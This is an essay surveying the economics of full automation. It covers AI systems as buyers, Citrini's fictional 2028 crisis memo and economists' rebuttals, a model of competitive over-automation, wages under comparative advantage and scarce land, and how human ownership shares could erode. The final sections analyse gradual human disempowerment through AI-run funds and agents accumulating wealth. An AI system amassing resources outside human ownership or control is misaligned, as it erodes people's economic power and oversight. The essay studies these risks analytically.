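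### What an AI system would buy

*Mathematical Analysis of Money in the Scope of Austerity* (2013) states the usual objection that somebody has to consume what firms make, then considers what would happen if machines also became consumers, for example when a factory robot needs parts. The paper says Marx could never have imagined this, but Tugan-Baranovsky had considered it more than a century earlier.

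*An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand* (cousin_it, 2026), a short post on the forum LessWrong from 24 November, is the latest version of the argument. In it, cousin_it argues that demand is worth nothing in itself. Lions would take any amount of food, but nobody goes into business to feed them because they have little to give in return. But an AI company could use electricity as a person uses food and do useful work in exchange, possibly with fewer resources. Such companies could trade with one another and use the proceeds to grow and acquire more land. In this picture, people resemble the small native creatures in the factory-building video game *Factorio*, which can offer the factory owner only twigs for the water the factory takes.

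The lion example is a good answer to the idea that firms would need to give people money so that people could buy their products. A firm that hands out $100 and gets it back for goods that cost $60 to make has lost $60. The answer is weaker when machines stand idle. If the goods cost almost nothing extra to make and the money comes from someone else, the firm profits even from a customer who has nothing to offer. These conditions are typical of a slump, so cousin_it's argument applies much better to the end state than to the transition.

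AI systems could be buyers in several ways. A shopping agent that finds someone a cheaper flight spends that person's money, so the demand is still human. An AI system that runs a steelworks and orders robots is buying investment goods for a firm, and a machine-only economy needs no other kind of buyer. An AI system that bought things because it enjoyed them would be a consumer in the full sense. The economy could balance at either of the extremes that Cousin_it's commenters imagine. One expects robots to build yachts directly for billionaires, and another replies that robots may build them for other robots.

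An AI system would need a way to make contracts and payments to buy anything in its own right. *The Robot Economy* described this in 2018 as a requirement for robots to take part in markets and judged that the demand side had barely developed. A company that a person nominally owns can already avoid the problem, since the company is the legal buyer even when software makes the decisions.

Legal capacity does not explain why anyone would keep investing forever. Human shareholders who reinvest every dollar usually mean to spend the money someday, or to leave it to somebody who will. If all owners felt this way, full reinvestment could last for decades but not indefinitely. It could continue indefinitely if owners wanted size, security or power for its own sake, or if the firms that reinvested most outgrew the rest. Pueyo (2018) develops the second idea in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge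 of artificial superintelligence*. Firms' total retained earnings equal their output minus wages, payments to households, depreciation and taxes. Firms that retain more can grow faster, so competition favours those that pay people less. In an economy without people, the only demand left would come from firms' investment. In Pueyo's view, this demand would serve no purpose and would exist because selection favours growth. Selection thus supplies a motive for investing, or a substitute for one, that Marx's table lacks. The argument depends on Pueyo's assumption that governments do little to restrain markets.

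### Citrini's crisis of 2028

The second question became a financial news story in February 2026. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is written as an investment memo from June 2028. The company, which sells investment research, presents it as a scenario rather than a prediction. In it, US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and share prices have fallen 38 percent from their peak in October 2026. Firms lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI, which then improves, allowing more layoffs. The workers spend less, so firms that sell to consumers come under pressure and turn to AI as well. Citrini says nothing would naturally stop this spiral.

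In Citrini's scenario, the first layoffs hit well-paid people. The top tenth of earners account for over half of consumer spending, so the loss of relatively few jobs does a lot of damage. High earners also owe much of the country's $13 trillion in mortgages. Falling sales do not slow the adoption of AI, because firms adopt it to cut costs. One company in the scenario spent $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI.

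In that example, wages fall by $30 million. Half of this goes to AI suppliers, who spend at least some of it on chips, electricity and buildings. The other $15 million becomes profit for the company's owners or lower prices for its customers. Total demand falls only if some of these recipients spend less of the money than the workers did. Citrini Research instead describes "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates, and says that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods.

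Economists replied within days. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht (2026) points out that every dollar of output is a dollar of income to someone. If labour's share of income falls from 56 to 46 percent, as in the scenario, the difference goes to capital owners, who consume it or save it, and savings finance investment. In *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), written for the trading firm Citadel Securities, Frank Flight similarly argues that if output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must be rising too.

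Ghost GDP therefore fails as a concept, because output cannot rise in the accounts while total spending falls. Both can fall together, though, and in Citrini's story the economy does enter a recession in 2027. Albrecht goes too far when he argues that the scenario's collapse in consumer spending is incompatible with its investment boom. Consumption of 0 and investment of 100 give the same total as 70 and 30. But investment would have to rise fast enough to replace the lost consumption. Citadel puts AI investment at about $650 billion, or 2 percent of GDP. American consumers spend about $22 trillion a year, so if their spending fell by a tenth, AI investment would have to more than quadruple to make up the loss.

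Albrecht also says that falling prices slow the spiral, because when AI makes a service cheaper, customers buy more of it or have money left for other things. Shearing (2026), in *On that AI "doom loop"*, written for the consultancy Capital Economics, argues that if AI agents put travel agencies out of business, the agencies lose income but travellers save money. Citrini generalises to the whole economy from the agencies' losses alone. This effect is real, but it does little to help people with no income, who cannot buy even cheap goods, or people with debts, since a mortgage does not shrink when prices fall.

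Shearing concedes that a slump is plausible if a few technology firms make very large profits and try to save them, because spending and income could then fall across the economy. Governments could respond by taxing those profits and spending the money, and the pandemic showed that they can act on a large scale. Citadel Securities says a lasting slump would require much faster adoption of AI, near-total replacement of labour, no response from governments, almost no new investment to absorb the profits, and computing power that can expand without limit. If computing power were limited, rising demand would push up its price, and firms would stop replacing workers once AI cost more than the workers did.

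Citadel meant the list to show that a slump is unlikely. But anyone asking about a machine-only economy is already assuming rapid adoption, near-total replacement of workers and plentiful computing. The open questions are whether governments act and whether investment absorbs the profits.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that some commentators saw support for Citrini in the "Engels' pause", a period in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when output per person rose but wages stagnated. The episode supports the fear that workers may gain nothing from growth for decades, but it counts against the fear that demand will collapse, since the economy kept growing. It is only a partial precedent, because full automation would eliminate wages rather than hold them still.

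The US economy and consumer spending were both still growing in the autumn of 2026. This is weak evidence against Citrini's scenario, which also has strong growth in 2026, with a recession starting in 2027.

### When owners save more than firms invest

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) argues that full automation without redistribution would cause a self-reinforcing collapse in demand. It writes output as *Y = A K^α L₂^β₂*, where *K* is capital and *L₂* is the work of AI systems, with no term for human labour. Wages are then zero, and the owners receive all the income. But the equation describes only how much the economy can produce, not who buys it. The collapse follows only if one also assumes that the owners neither consume nor invest what they receive.

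In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves, and everyone may be better off. But once machines take over the groves too, the workers earn nothing and can buy nothing. The machines could supply 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200 in total, so most of the machines stand idle.

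He then gives a numerical example of a larger economy, in which workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents. At first workers get 60 percent of income, so people spend an average of 62 cents of each extra dollar. Another 38 of consumption does not depend on income. With no investment, output must equal consumption, so it is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62), or 100. Automation then cuts labour's share to 5 percent, and average spending out of an extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents. Cheaper goods raise the fixed part of consumption only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52, even though the economy could produce more than before.

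The obvious remedy for weak demand is more investment. Using a version of the model that includes investment, Imas calculates that firms would have to invest more than half of output to keep it at 100, compared with 15 percent before. Interest rates would have to fall far enough to make that attractive. If rates cannot fall that far, firms invest less because they expect weak sales, which weakens sales further, and output ends up at about 37.

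Whether interest rates would have to fall depends on what machines can do. Imas considers investment of more than half of output unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. Automated loops of von Neumann's kind would provide those projects, because each new machine earns a return equal to the growth rate. Owners therefore have good reason to invest even if nobody wants to consume more. Imas's trap is most likely before such loops exist, when machines can already replace most paid workers but cannot yet expand without them. Interest rates also depend on how fast the machine-making industries can expand. Binder's model of the American transition limits that speed, so for a few years owners might want to invest more than those industries could supply.

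Imas himself doubts that output would fall, because automation will probably be gradual, rich people keep finding new things to want, and governments would probably intervene before a collapse. He still thinks weak demand could hold growth towards the lower end of current forecasts. He suggests a fund that gives everyone a share of the growing income from capital.

Automation could also cause problems by reducing saving. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which workers save part of their wages for old age and these savings pay for new capital. Automation lowers wages, so the young save less and the capital stock shrinks over time. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which part of the investment that automation needs during the transition may still come out of wages, even as automation reduces them. If owners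 saved most of their growing income, that would solve the shortage of saving but worsen the shortage of spending that Citrini describes.

### Why firms might automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why competing firms would lay off workers even if doing so threatens every firm's sales. The argument is easiest to follow in dollars, using the paper's illustrative proportions.

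In a simple example, ten identical firms sell the same product and share total sales equally. Each job pays $100, and AI can do it for $30, so a firm saves $70 by replacing a worker. The worker recovers 30 percent of the lost wage from a new job or from benefits, and so has $70 less to spend. Workers spend half their income on the product, so the firms' total sales fall by $35. The firm that made the layoff loses only $3.50 of that, and its rivals lose the other $31.50. When it decides whether to replace the worker, it therefore weighs the $70 saving against a loss of $3.50 rather than the full $35.

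Some jobs are harder to automate than others. Suppose the extra cost of fitting AI into a job rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $100 for the hardest. A firm keeps automating until this cost uses up its remaining gain. Let *s* be the saving per job, *ℓ* the spending lost per layoff, *N* the number of firms, and *k* the integration cost of the hardest job. The share of jobs automated is then:

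- if each firm decides alone: (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) ÷ *k*
- if the firms decide jointly: (*s* − *ℓ*) ÷ *k*

With ten firms the first formula gives 66.5 percent, and with very many firms it approaches 70 percent. The second gives 35 percent. In a highly competitive market, firms therefore automate at twice the rate that would maximize their joint profit. The difference is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) ÷ *k*. It is zero when there is only one firm, because that firm bears the whole loss, and it grows with the number of competitors.

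If the firms stopped at 35 percent, each would earn about $6 more per original job than before AI arrived. At 70 percent they save $49 per job but lose $24.50 in sales and spend $24.50 on integration, so they gain nothing. Workers' total income falls to about three quarters of its old level at 35 percent and to about half at 70 percent. Firms and workers would both prefer 35 percent to 70. But no firm gains by stopping there alone, even with perfect foresight, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales by the same amount whatever it does.

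If integration cost nothing, the problem could become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Suppose there were ten firms and AI cost $80 per job. Each firm would save $20 but lose only $3.50 by replacing a worker, so all would replace all their workers, and each would end up $15 poorer per job.

### Where the rest of the money goes

In the baseline model, owners spend none of their profits on the product, and the $30 a firm pays for AI does not return as sales either. Demand from other sources stays fixed as firms automate. These assumptions may be reasonable for a single industry, since restaurant owners, for example, do not spend their profits mainly in restaurants. For a whole economy, they leave out the spending that would have to replace wages.

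Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax the first assumption in an extension. If owners spend a fraction *h* of their profits on the product, the spending lost per layoff falls from *ℓ* to *ℓ* − *hs*. In the example, this is $35 minus *h* times $70, which reaches zero when owners spend half. They consider this unlikely, and where a layoff costs more in sales than it saves in wages, no fraction below one would be enough. But they are considering only owners' consumption. A seller receives the same money whether an owner buys dinner or a new machine, so in a whole economy *h* should include investment, and then half would not be hard to reach. If AI suppliers also spent all of the $30 they are paid on the output of the same economy, the loss would fall from $35 to $5, and owners would have to spend only about 7 percent of the savings from the layoff to cancel it.

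Other extensions make less difference or make matters worse. Falling wages reduce the incentive to automate but do not make firms take account of their rivals' losses. Better AI, which produces more per job, widens the gap because each firm expects to take customers from the others, but all expand together and the gains cancel out. Customers get more for their money as prices fall, and the paper acknowledges that its measure of welfare misses this benefit. A universal basic income would raise every firm's sales by a fixed amount, so it could prevent a slump, but it would not change how many jobs firms automate. The paper's remedy is a tax on each automated job equal to the sales other firms lose as a result, which is $31.50 in the example with ten firms.

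*When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand*, a newsletter review by Aiwithmike, criticises the model for its single closed industry, its identical firms, its owners who spend nothing, and its treatment of the cost and abilities of AI as known and fixed. The reviewer adds that the effect would change sign if laid-off workers quickly found better-paid jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas agree on this last point and show that firms would then automate too little, though they note that displaced workers have usually suffered lasting losses of income. They regard the single industry as a cautious assumption, because in a larger economy layoffs in one industry would also hurt sales in others. Their argument leaves out the firms that make chips, robots and power stations, whose sales would rise.

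Technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, so the paper proposes that mass layoffs together with falling profits would be a sign of the trap. This combination had not appeared by early 2026. According to Lichtenberg, analysts at the Bank of America Institute wrote in February that profits were rising relative to wages. The test is still inconclusive, because layoffs have not yet reached the scale at which the paper predicts the effect.

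Even if the model describes the next few years well, it cannot show whether an economy without people would work. Its results depend on the spending lost when one more worker loses a job, and once nobody has a job, there is no such spending to lose. It covers a single period and has no investment or growth, so it cannot represent an economy sustained by building more machines. Its main result also weakens as automation gets easier. If integrating AI into even the hardest job cost less than $35, the firms in the example would automate every job whether they decided alone or together, and layoffs would no longer exceed the level that maximizes their joint profits.

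## Would there still be work that people could sell?

Even if machines could do every job better than any person, some jobs might remain open to people, because a machine that is busy with one task cannot do another. Economists call this principle comparative advantage, and David Ricardo used it two centuries ago to explain how a country can gain from trading with a neighbour that makes everything more efficiently. The principle guarantees some gain from trade, but not a wage that anyone could live on. Whether people could live on their wages depends largely on the competing demand for the land, energy and water they need.

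### Why the worse doctor keeps her job

The economics writer Noah Smith applied the principle to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026). In his example, a block of computing power can run either an AI doctor for an hour, which is worth $1,000, or an AI electrical engineer, which is worth $2,000. A human doctor's hour is worth $200. If the AI does engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200, compared with $1,000 if the AI sees the patient and the human does nothing.

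The AI system is five times as fast as the human doctor, so it could handle the human's one-hour appointment in 12 minutes. But it could do $400 worth of engineering in that time, and the appointment is worth only $200. A clinic therefore gains by employing the human doctor at any wage below $200 an hour.

Smith compares the AI system to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on deals. Computing power limits AI as time limits the venture capitalist, and people can work without using any of it. The comparison depends on computing power being scarce.

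### When the replacement costs less than the groceries

Suppose computing power becomes far more plentiful. Firms take on the most valuable engineering projects first, so each extra machine-hour adds less than the one before. When a machine-hour is worth only $500, AI systems see patients as well, and the fifth of an hour that replaces the human doctor costs $100. No clinic will then pay her more than that. In general:

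highest hourly wage = machine-hours needed to replace an hour of human work × value of a machine-hour

If the doctor works eight hours a day and needs $80 a day for food, rent and heating, she has to earn $10 an hour. Once a machine-hour is worth $40, she can earn at most $8 an hour, or $64 a day. She still gains from trade, but she cannot live on $64 a day. *Why I'm worried about job loss* similarly points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks while earning a fraction of today's wages.

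Smith expects the value of a machine-hour to rise instead. He argues that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, so diverting it to lesser tasks means giving up more and more value. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a different result with a formal model. He assumes that AI can do all work if it has enough computing power, that computing power grows without limit, and that doubling all inputs doubles output. The value of an extra unit of computing power then settles at a constant level, and total spending on computing keeps growing only because there is more of it. Wages also stop rising, at or below the value of the computing power that would replace the worker.

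Restrepo also explains why people could not keep a whole essential field to themselves. If AI did all the engineering and people did all the medicine, engineering output would double whenever computing power doubled, but the number of medical appointments would stay the same. Appointments would eventually become so expensive that it would be profitable to move some computing power into medicine. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, in which a large country can produce both goods and set their relative price. People might keep work that growth does not depend on, such as crafts or hospitality, but only because they already do it for less than a machine would cost.

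In this model, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo estimates that a human brain does 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second and that all the world's computers together do about 10^21, as many as 100,000 brains at most. By that measure computing power is still very scarce, which supports Smith for now. But once computers had 100 times the computing power of all human brains combined, wages would be at most about 1 percent of GDP.

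Even so, Restrepo proves that total wages would never fall below their level before AI. Suppose a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they used to. If wages in the economy with AI were lower than before, the move would raise total output. But competitive markets already produce as much as possible, so those wages cannot be lower. The doctor's $8 seemed too little to live on because her living costs stayed at $80 a day. Machines that treat patients cheaply should also grow food and build houses cheaply, so her costs might fall as fast as her pay.

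The proof covers total wages, so some workers could still lose a great deal. If computing power limits automation, Restrepo expects workers to move gradually from task to task. If automation depends instead on better algorithms, wages can drop overnight when AI learns the last task left to a profession. Average pay could also be misleading. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* finds that as automation nears completion, total pay can shrink while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. For example, if 100 jobs paying $50,000 become ten paying $60,000, average pay rises by 20 percent but total pay falls by 88 percent.

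The proof also requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. Restrepo concedes that if production needs land as well, the zone without AI has to compete for it with everyone else.

### More workers on the same land

Matthew Barnett examines an economy with scarce land in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in January 2025. He writes output as

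*Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c*, with *a + b + c* = 1,

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* labour, *K* capital and *W* land. Labour includes machines that can do anything a worker can. Kulveit and colleagues borrow a term for this from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, "worker-replacing technological change". Such machines compete with workers, whereas earlier ones mostly took over narrow tasks or made workers more productive.

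Suppose labour receives 60 percent of income, capital 30 percent and land 10 percent. If the labour force grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 60 percent, because ten times as many workers share the same tools. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage falls by only 21 percent. If both grow a thousandfold, output rises about 500-fold and the wage halves. Barnett thinks labour could grow faster than capital early on, since computing power doubles every few years but doubling the American railway network would be a huge task.

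Better technology could easily make up for that, since *A* would only have to double while labour and capital grew a thousandfold. Barnett therefore thinks wages could plausibly rise for many years after AI can do every job. He does not expect technology to improve forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, scarce land pushes wages down again.

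However, technology cannot stop wages from falling when they are measured in land. In this formula, the amount of land that an hour's pay can rent is (*a* ÷ *c*) × (*W* ÷ *L*). *A* does not appear because any invention that raises wages raises rents by the same proportion. If labour grew a thousandfold, someone whose pay once rented a hectare could rent only 10 square metres. That might be enough if food came from stacked indoor farms and people lived in towers, but not if it still took a field to feed a person. The formula assumes that land's share of income stays at 10 percent. If machines could easily do without land, rents would rise less.

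Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved, labour became scarcer and pay recovered. Machines that can replace people remove this limit, because they keep working at any wage that covers their own energy and upkeep. Barnett argues that even an AI system no more energy-efficient than a brain would do more work per unit of energy than a person, because it does not tire or lose concentration. He guesses, without deriving the odds from the formula, that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100.

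Steve Newman, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, replies to Smith that Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is strong. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a forum discussion of Maxwell Tabarrok's more hopeful view, describes a case that Ricardo did not consider, in which the resources that keep a person alive could produce more AI labour instead. The owner of a wheat field, for example, can replace the crop with solar panels that power machines, whereas England could not turn Portugal's grain into more English workers.

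Smith accepts much of this, but says comparative advantage still protects people while something limits AI without limiting them. Computing power is such a limit, but energy is not, since people need it too. He expects chips to remain the tighter constraint because the cost of a chip plant doubles every four years while energy prices have hardly changed. That may hold for decades while chip-making depends on rare equipment and skills. In an economy that had achieved closure, though, machines would build the chip plants as well, and the remaining limits would be land, energy and ores. Comparative advantage would therefore protect people less at that point than during the transition.

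### Buyers who want a person

Some customers might insist on a human. Smith imagines a society so rich that nobody hesitates to pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. If a machine could do the same job for $50, people would pay those prices only if they cared who did the work. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Imas and the economist Phil Trammell, discusses the "relational sector" as something that might stay scarce.

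*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for wanting a person to do a job. A therapist's attention may matter because a person chose to give it. A handmade bowl may be valuable because a person made it. And the law may require a licensed professional to take responsibility for a decision even when AI helps make it, though that demand lasts only as long as the law does. The paper also warns that if human care becomes a luxury, the extra money may not reach the women, migrants and low-paid workers who provide most of it today.

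Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested whether buyers pay more for human work. Their three experiments involved 1,025 Americans and more than 1,600 simple computer games. Human producers improved a basic game by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, and an AI system did the same job alone. Buyers then bid real money to play a game for at least a minute. In the first experiment, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI system's games and 37 cents for the humans'. Games by professional designers and other creative workers also lost to the AI system's. The human producers had expected their games to do better than the AI system's.

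Telling buyers who had designed a game made no measurable difference. They bid 6.8 cents more for the AI system's games when they did not know and 6.0 cents more when they did. This is good evidence that a "made by humans" label adds little to a cheap digital product. It is weaker evidence about handmade goods, since the human designers also used AI, and the experiment did not cover services in which the customer meets the worker. Restrepo doubts that even those services are safe from AI. He asks whether anyone would deny sick children a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

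Selling human company also requires customers with money. Imagine 100 people who work only for one another as cooks, musicians and therapists. Each spends $30 a day on the others' services and $20 on food and electricity from automated firms. The $3,000 they pay one another stays in the group, but $2,000 leaves every day. Unless that much comes back through wages, dividends or benefits, they will soon run out of money. AI systems would replace the missing income only if they bought human services themselves. A few rich owners could supply it, but everyone else's living would then depend on what those owners wanted to buy.

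The group could also stop buying from machines. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a fixed sum of money circulating among agents that each decide whom to buy from. In some equilibria, the weaker agents buy nothing from much stronger ones and so gain nothing from them. The model leaves out land, but a hundred people who gave up automated food would need fields, and they would have to hold on to those fields even if others could pay more for them.

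### How output can rise while people go without

Suppose a valley has 1,000 units of water a year. A household farm uses one unit to grow $100 of food, and a data centre can use one unit to produce services worth $500. At first, 1,000 households use all the water and produce $100,000 of food a year. Then data centres rent 900 units at $150 each, more than a farm can pay. The valley's measured output more than quadruples, to $460,000 a year, but its food output falls by 90 percent. The 900 households that had been renting that water have to leave. They are like the creatures in cousin_it's comparison, who can offer only twigs for water.

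Markets have done similar things before. Smith points to the Colorado River, where large farms take most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short, and to India in the late nineteenth century, where growing cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions. Having plenty of one necessity also doesn't help someone who cannot afford another. Horses, for example, disappeared from cities even though their feed was getting cheaper, because stables took up valuable land and horses took up people's time.

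Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment absolute if people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, and relative if they stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of resources. In the absolute case, entertainment and even new drugs might be nearly free while food and housing were unaffordable. Firms might stop supplying some goods because it was no longer worthwhile. If 10,000 households split the $1 million yearly cost of running a water network, each pays $100, but if only 1,000 can still pay, each has to pay $1,000.

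Automation does not always make land more expensive. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows that when factories become more productive, rents rise only if total spending on their products falls. If a household used to spend $50 on manufactured goods and now needs only $20, it has $30 left, and it will use some of that to bid up the price of a house by the sea. If it responds to lower prices by buying so much more that it spends $60, rents fall. But Song assumes that factories use no land. In the valley, machines need the same water as people, so household spending habits would offer much less protection.

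A government could reserve some of the water for households. If it reserved 400 units, the valley would produce $340,000 instead of $460,000, still more than three times as much as before the data centres came. Smith favours limits of this kind on data centres. They would leave people more land and energy, and they would keep machine time scarce, which raises the wage at which a human is still worth hiring. More land and energy would also help, and Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of both.

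Taxes on the data centres could also pay for the households' food. A cash payment would have to rise with the price of necessities, or it would lose its value as water became more expensive. Song shows that cash leaves recipients at least as well off, in their own judgement, as goods of the same cost, but that supplying goods directly is the cheapest way to guarantee everyone a minimum amount. Wages would matter much less if people had other income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect living standards to rise sharply even as wages collapse, partly because people earn money from investments. Households that owned the valley's water would collect rent directly from the data centres and could buy food from elsewhere, as long as farmers there still had water to grow it.

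## Could people remain the owners?

People who owned the mines, data centres and robot factories could live well without working for as long as the courts upheld their ownership. How long they would remain the main owners depends on the human ownership share, the fraction of all productive wealth that belongs to people, including what they own through companies, pension funds and governments. This share falls whenever other owners earn the same return as people but spend a smaller part of it, even if nobody seizes people's property.

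### An owner that never spends

Suppose people own 90 of every 100 units of wealth, and the other 10 belong to an AI-run investment fund with no human beneficiaries. Both earn 20 percent a year. The fund spends nothing on itself, so its 10 units become 12. People's 90 would become 108, but they consume 3 percent of their starting wealth, or 2.7 units, and end the year with 105.3. The human share of wealth falls from 90 to 89.8 percent.

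Let *r* be the return, *c* the fraction of their wealth that people consume each year, and *s* the human share.

- Human wealth grows at *r* − *c*.
- Non-human wealth grows at *r*.
- Total wealth grows at *r* − *c* × *s*, because only people consume.

The share grows at the rate for human wealth minus the rate for total wealth, which is −*c* × (1 − *s*). Multiplying by *s* gives the yearly change:

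change in *s* = −*c* × *s* × (1 − *s*)

The return cancels out, so ownership shifts at the same speed in a booming economy as in a sluggish one. The ratio of human to non-human wealth shrinks by 3 percent a year. It starts at 9 to 1 and takes about 73 years to reach 1 to 1, when people own half. After another 73 years, they own 10 percent. Once people's share is small, it halves about every 23 years.

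People could become enormously richer before they lose their majority. At a 20 percent return, their wealth grows by 17 percent a year, so in the 73 years it takes to lose the majority, their wealth and spending both multiply about 250,000 times. At a 5 percent return, they only quadruple. If the return fell below 3 percent, perhaps because land and ore had run short, people would be spending their capital and getting poorer. Even a vastly larger fortune might buy less land than before if the other owners wanted land too.

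If people own exactly 100 percent of wealth, their share does not fall, because (1 − *s*) is zero. However much they consume, the only effect is slower growth. Their share can fall only once a non-human owner exists. An owner that started with 1 percent of all wealth would take about 153 years to own half, and one that started with 0.1 percent would take about 230 years.

These times depend on how much faster the fund's wealth grows than people's. If the fund spent 1 percent of its wealth a year on its own projects, the gap would narrow to 2 percentage points and the decline in people's share would slow by a third. If the fund also invested better than people did, the gap would widen again. People may also consume more than 3 percent of their wealth a year. If they spent half of a 20 percent return, they would consume 10 percent of their wealth a year, and their share would fall from 90 percent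 to half in 22 years.

### Rich people with enough

The calculation assumes that people's spending keeps pace with their wealth. Suppose instead that the people with 90 units keep consuming 2.7 units a year however rich they become. At a 20 percent return, 13.5 units of wealth produce 2.7 a year indefinitely, enough to cover their spending. Their other 76.5 units can grow as fast as the fund's 10, so the human share falls from 90 percent and settles at 88 percent. At a 5 percent return, covering the same spending takes 54 units, and the share settles at 78 percent.

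People could let their spending grow without losing control of the economy, as long as it grew more slowly than their returns and their wealth could cover it. So much depends on whether very rich people run out of things to buy. Imas expects them to keep finding new ones. But Trammell and Patel write in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that richer people save a larger share of their income, all the way up the income distribution.

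Differences among people also matter. Suppose 1 of the 90 human units belongs to a family that reinvests everything, while everyone else consumes 3 percent a year. The family's holdings grow as fast as the fund's, and everyone else's grow more slowly. In the long run, people still own one eleventh of the economy, about 9 percent, but nearly all of that belongs to the family.

### How wealth could leave human hands

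Companies already keep part of their profits, and an automated company might keep nearly all of them. If people hold the shares, they still own this wealth, because retained earnings make the shares more valuable. People lose ownership only if no person ultimately owns the company, as when it belongs to a fund that belongs to nobody.

Bequests could produce such funds without any change in how people think about AI. A founder with no children might leave a robot company to a foundation for exploring space and appoint an AI system to run it. Foundations have existed for centuries, and Trammell and Patel expect them to own a growing share of an automated economy, along with family trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital. American foundations must spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel think this rule would hardly matter if interest rates were many times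 higher. A foundation could then keep growing despite the rule, but its share of the economy would also depend on how much everyone else spent. A foundation that paid out 5 percent would gain share if other owners consumed 10 percent of their wealth, but not if they consumed 3 percent.

An AI system might also earn money. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses corporations that AI systems run on behalf of human owners. An owner would not normally let the AI use company assets for its own goals, but if the company was doing well, the owner might rationally offer it a salary by letting it use some of the assets as it liked. If people begin with all the wealth, consume 3 percent of theirs each year, and pay another 0.1 percent to AI systems that save all of it, people's share falls to half in about 112 years. If they paid 1 percent, it would take 40 years. A small steady payment therefore reduces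 people's share much faster than a small one-time gift.

The law is an obstacle to AI systems owning property, but an AI system that runs a foundation does not need to be a legal person, because the foundation can hold the title. According to *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026), the legal scholar Oberson considers it unviable to give AI systems legal personhood or make them taxpayers, and wants identifiable human or corporate owners to owe the tax.

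In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the blogger Beren describes a less deliberate way people could lose ownership. He imagines AI agents that trade on their own account while people own all the capital. To keep everything, people would have to charge each agent the most it could afford to pay for using that capital, and they would not know how much that was. Similarly, landlords in the Industrial Revolution knew what a field was worth to a farmer, but not to someone who wanted to build a factory on it. If the going rent was $100 and the factory owner would have paid $1,000, the factory owner kept $900 and could start buying fields.

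Beren argues that if newcomers capture even 1 percent of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically, eventually to almost nothing. That is correct, but it could be very slow. If people received 99 percent of the new wealth that their capital produced, their share would halve only after the economy had doubled 100 times. If they received half, it would halve every time the economy quadrupled. Beren thinks today's established owners probably capture less than half of new value, and his conclusion depends much more on this guess than on the 1 percent example. But the guess is about a world in which the newcomers are people, so the wealth that older fortunes lose to new founders stays in human hands.

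Beren doubts that people could avoid the leak by owning a slice of everything. An index fund holds established companies, but most growth in an economic revolution comes from new ones, many of which need little outside money. Nineteenth-century factory owners, for example, often borrowed enough to build one mill and paid for more out of profits.

### Would people's own AI protect them?

Beren's main historical example is the landed aristocracy. It owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, yet within one or two centuries it had become a minor force. A reader in the forum discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* objects that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others reply that this average includes only the families that survived. Europe had perhaps three to four million nobles in the eighteenth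 century, and very few of their descendants live on rents from land today.

Both observations fit the arithmetic, since a family can stay rich while its share of the economy collapses. But the example is mixed evidence about AI. Revolutions and land reforms took many of the estates, so it does not cleanly test what happens when property titles are honoured. The aristocrats also had to rely on managers and engineers who were building fortunes of their own.

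Another reader argues that people would have none of the landlords' ignorance if they had AI systems that reliably worked for them. The reader compares them to aristocrats who owned 90 percent of the capital and also had 90 percent of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. The reader thinks people would then keep most of the capital, even if some AI systems worked for their own benefit.

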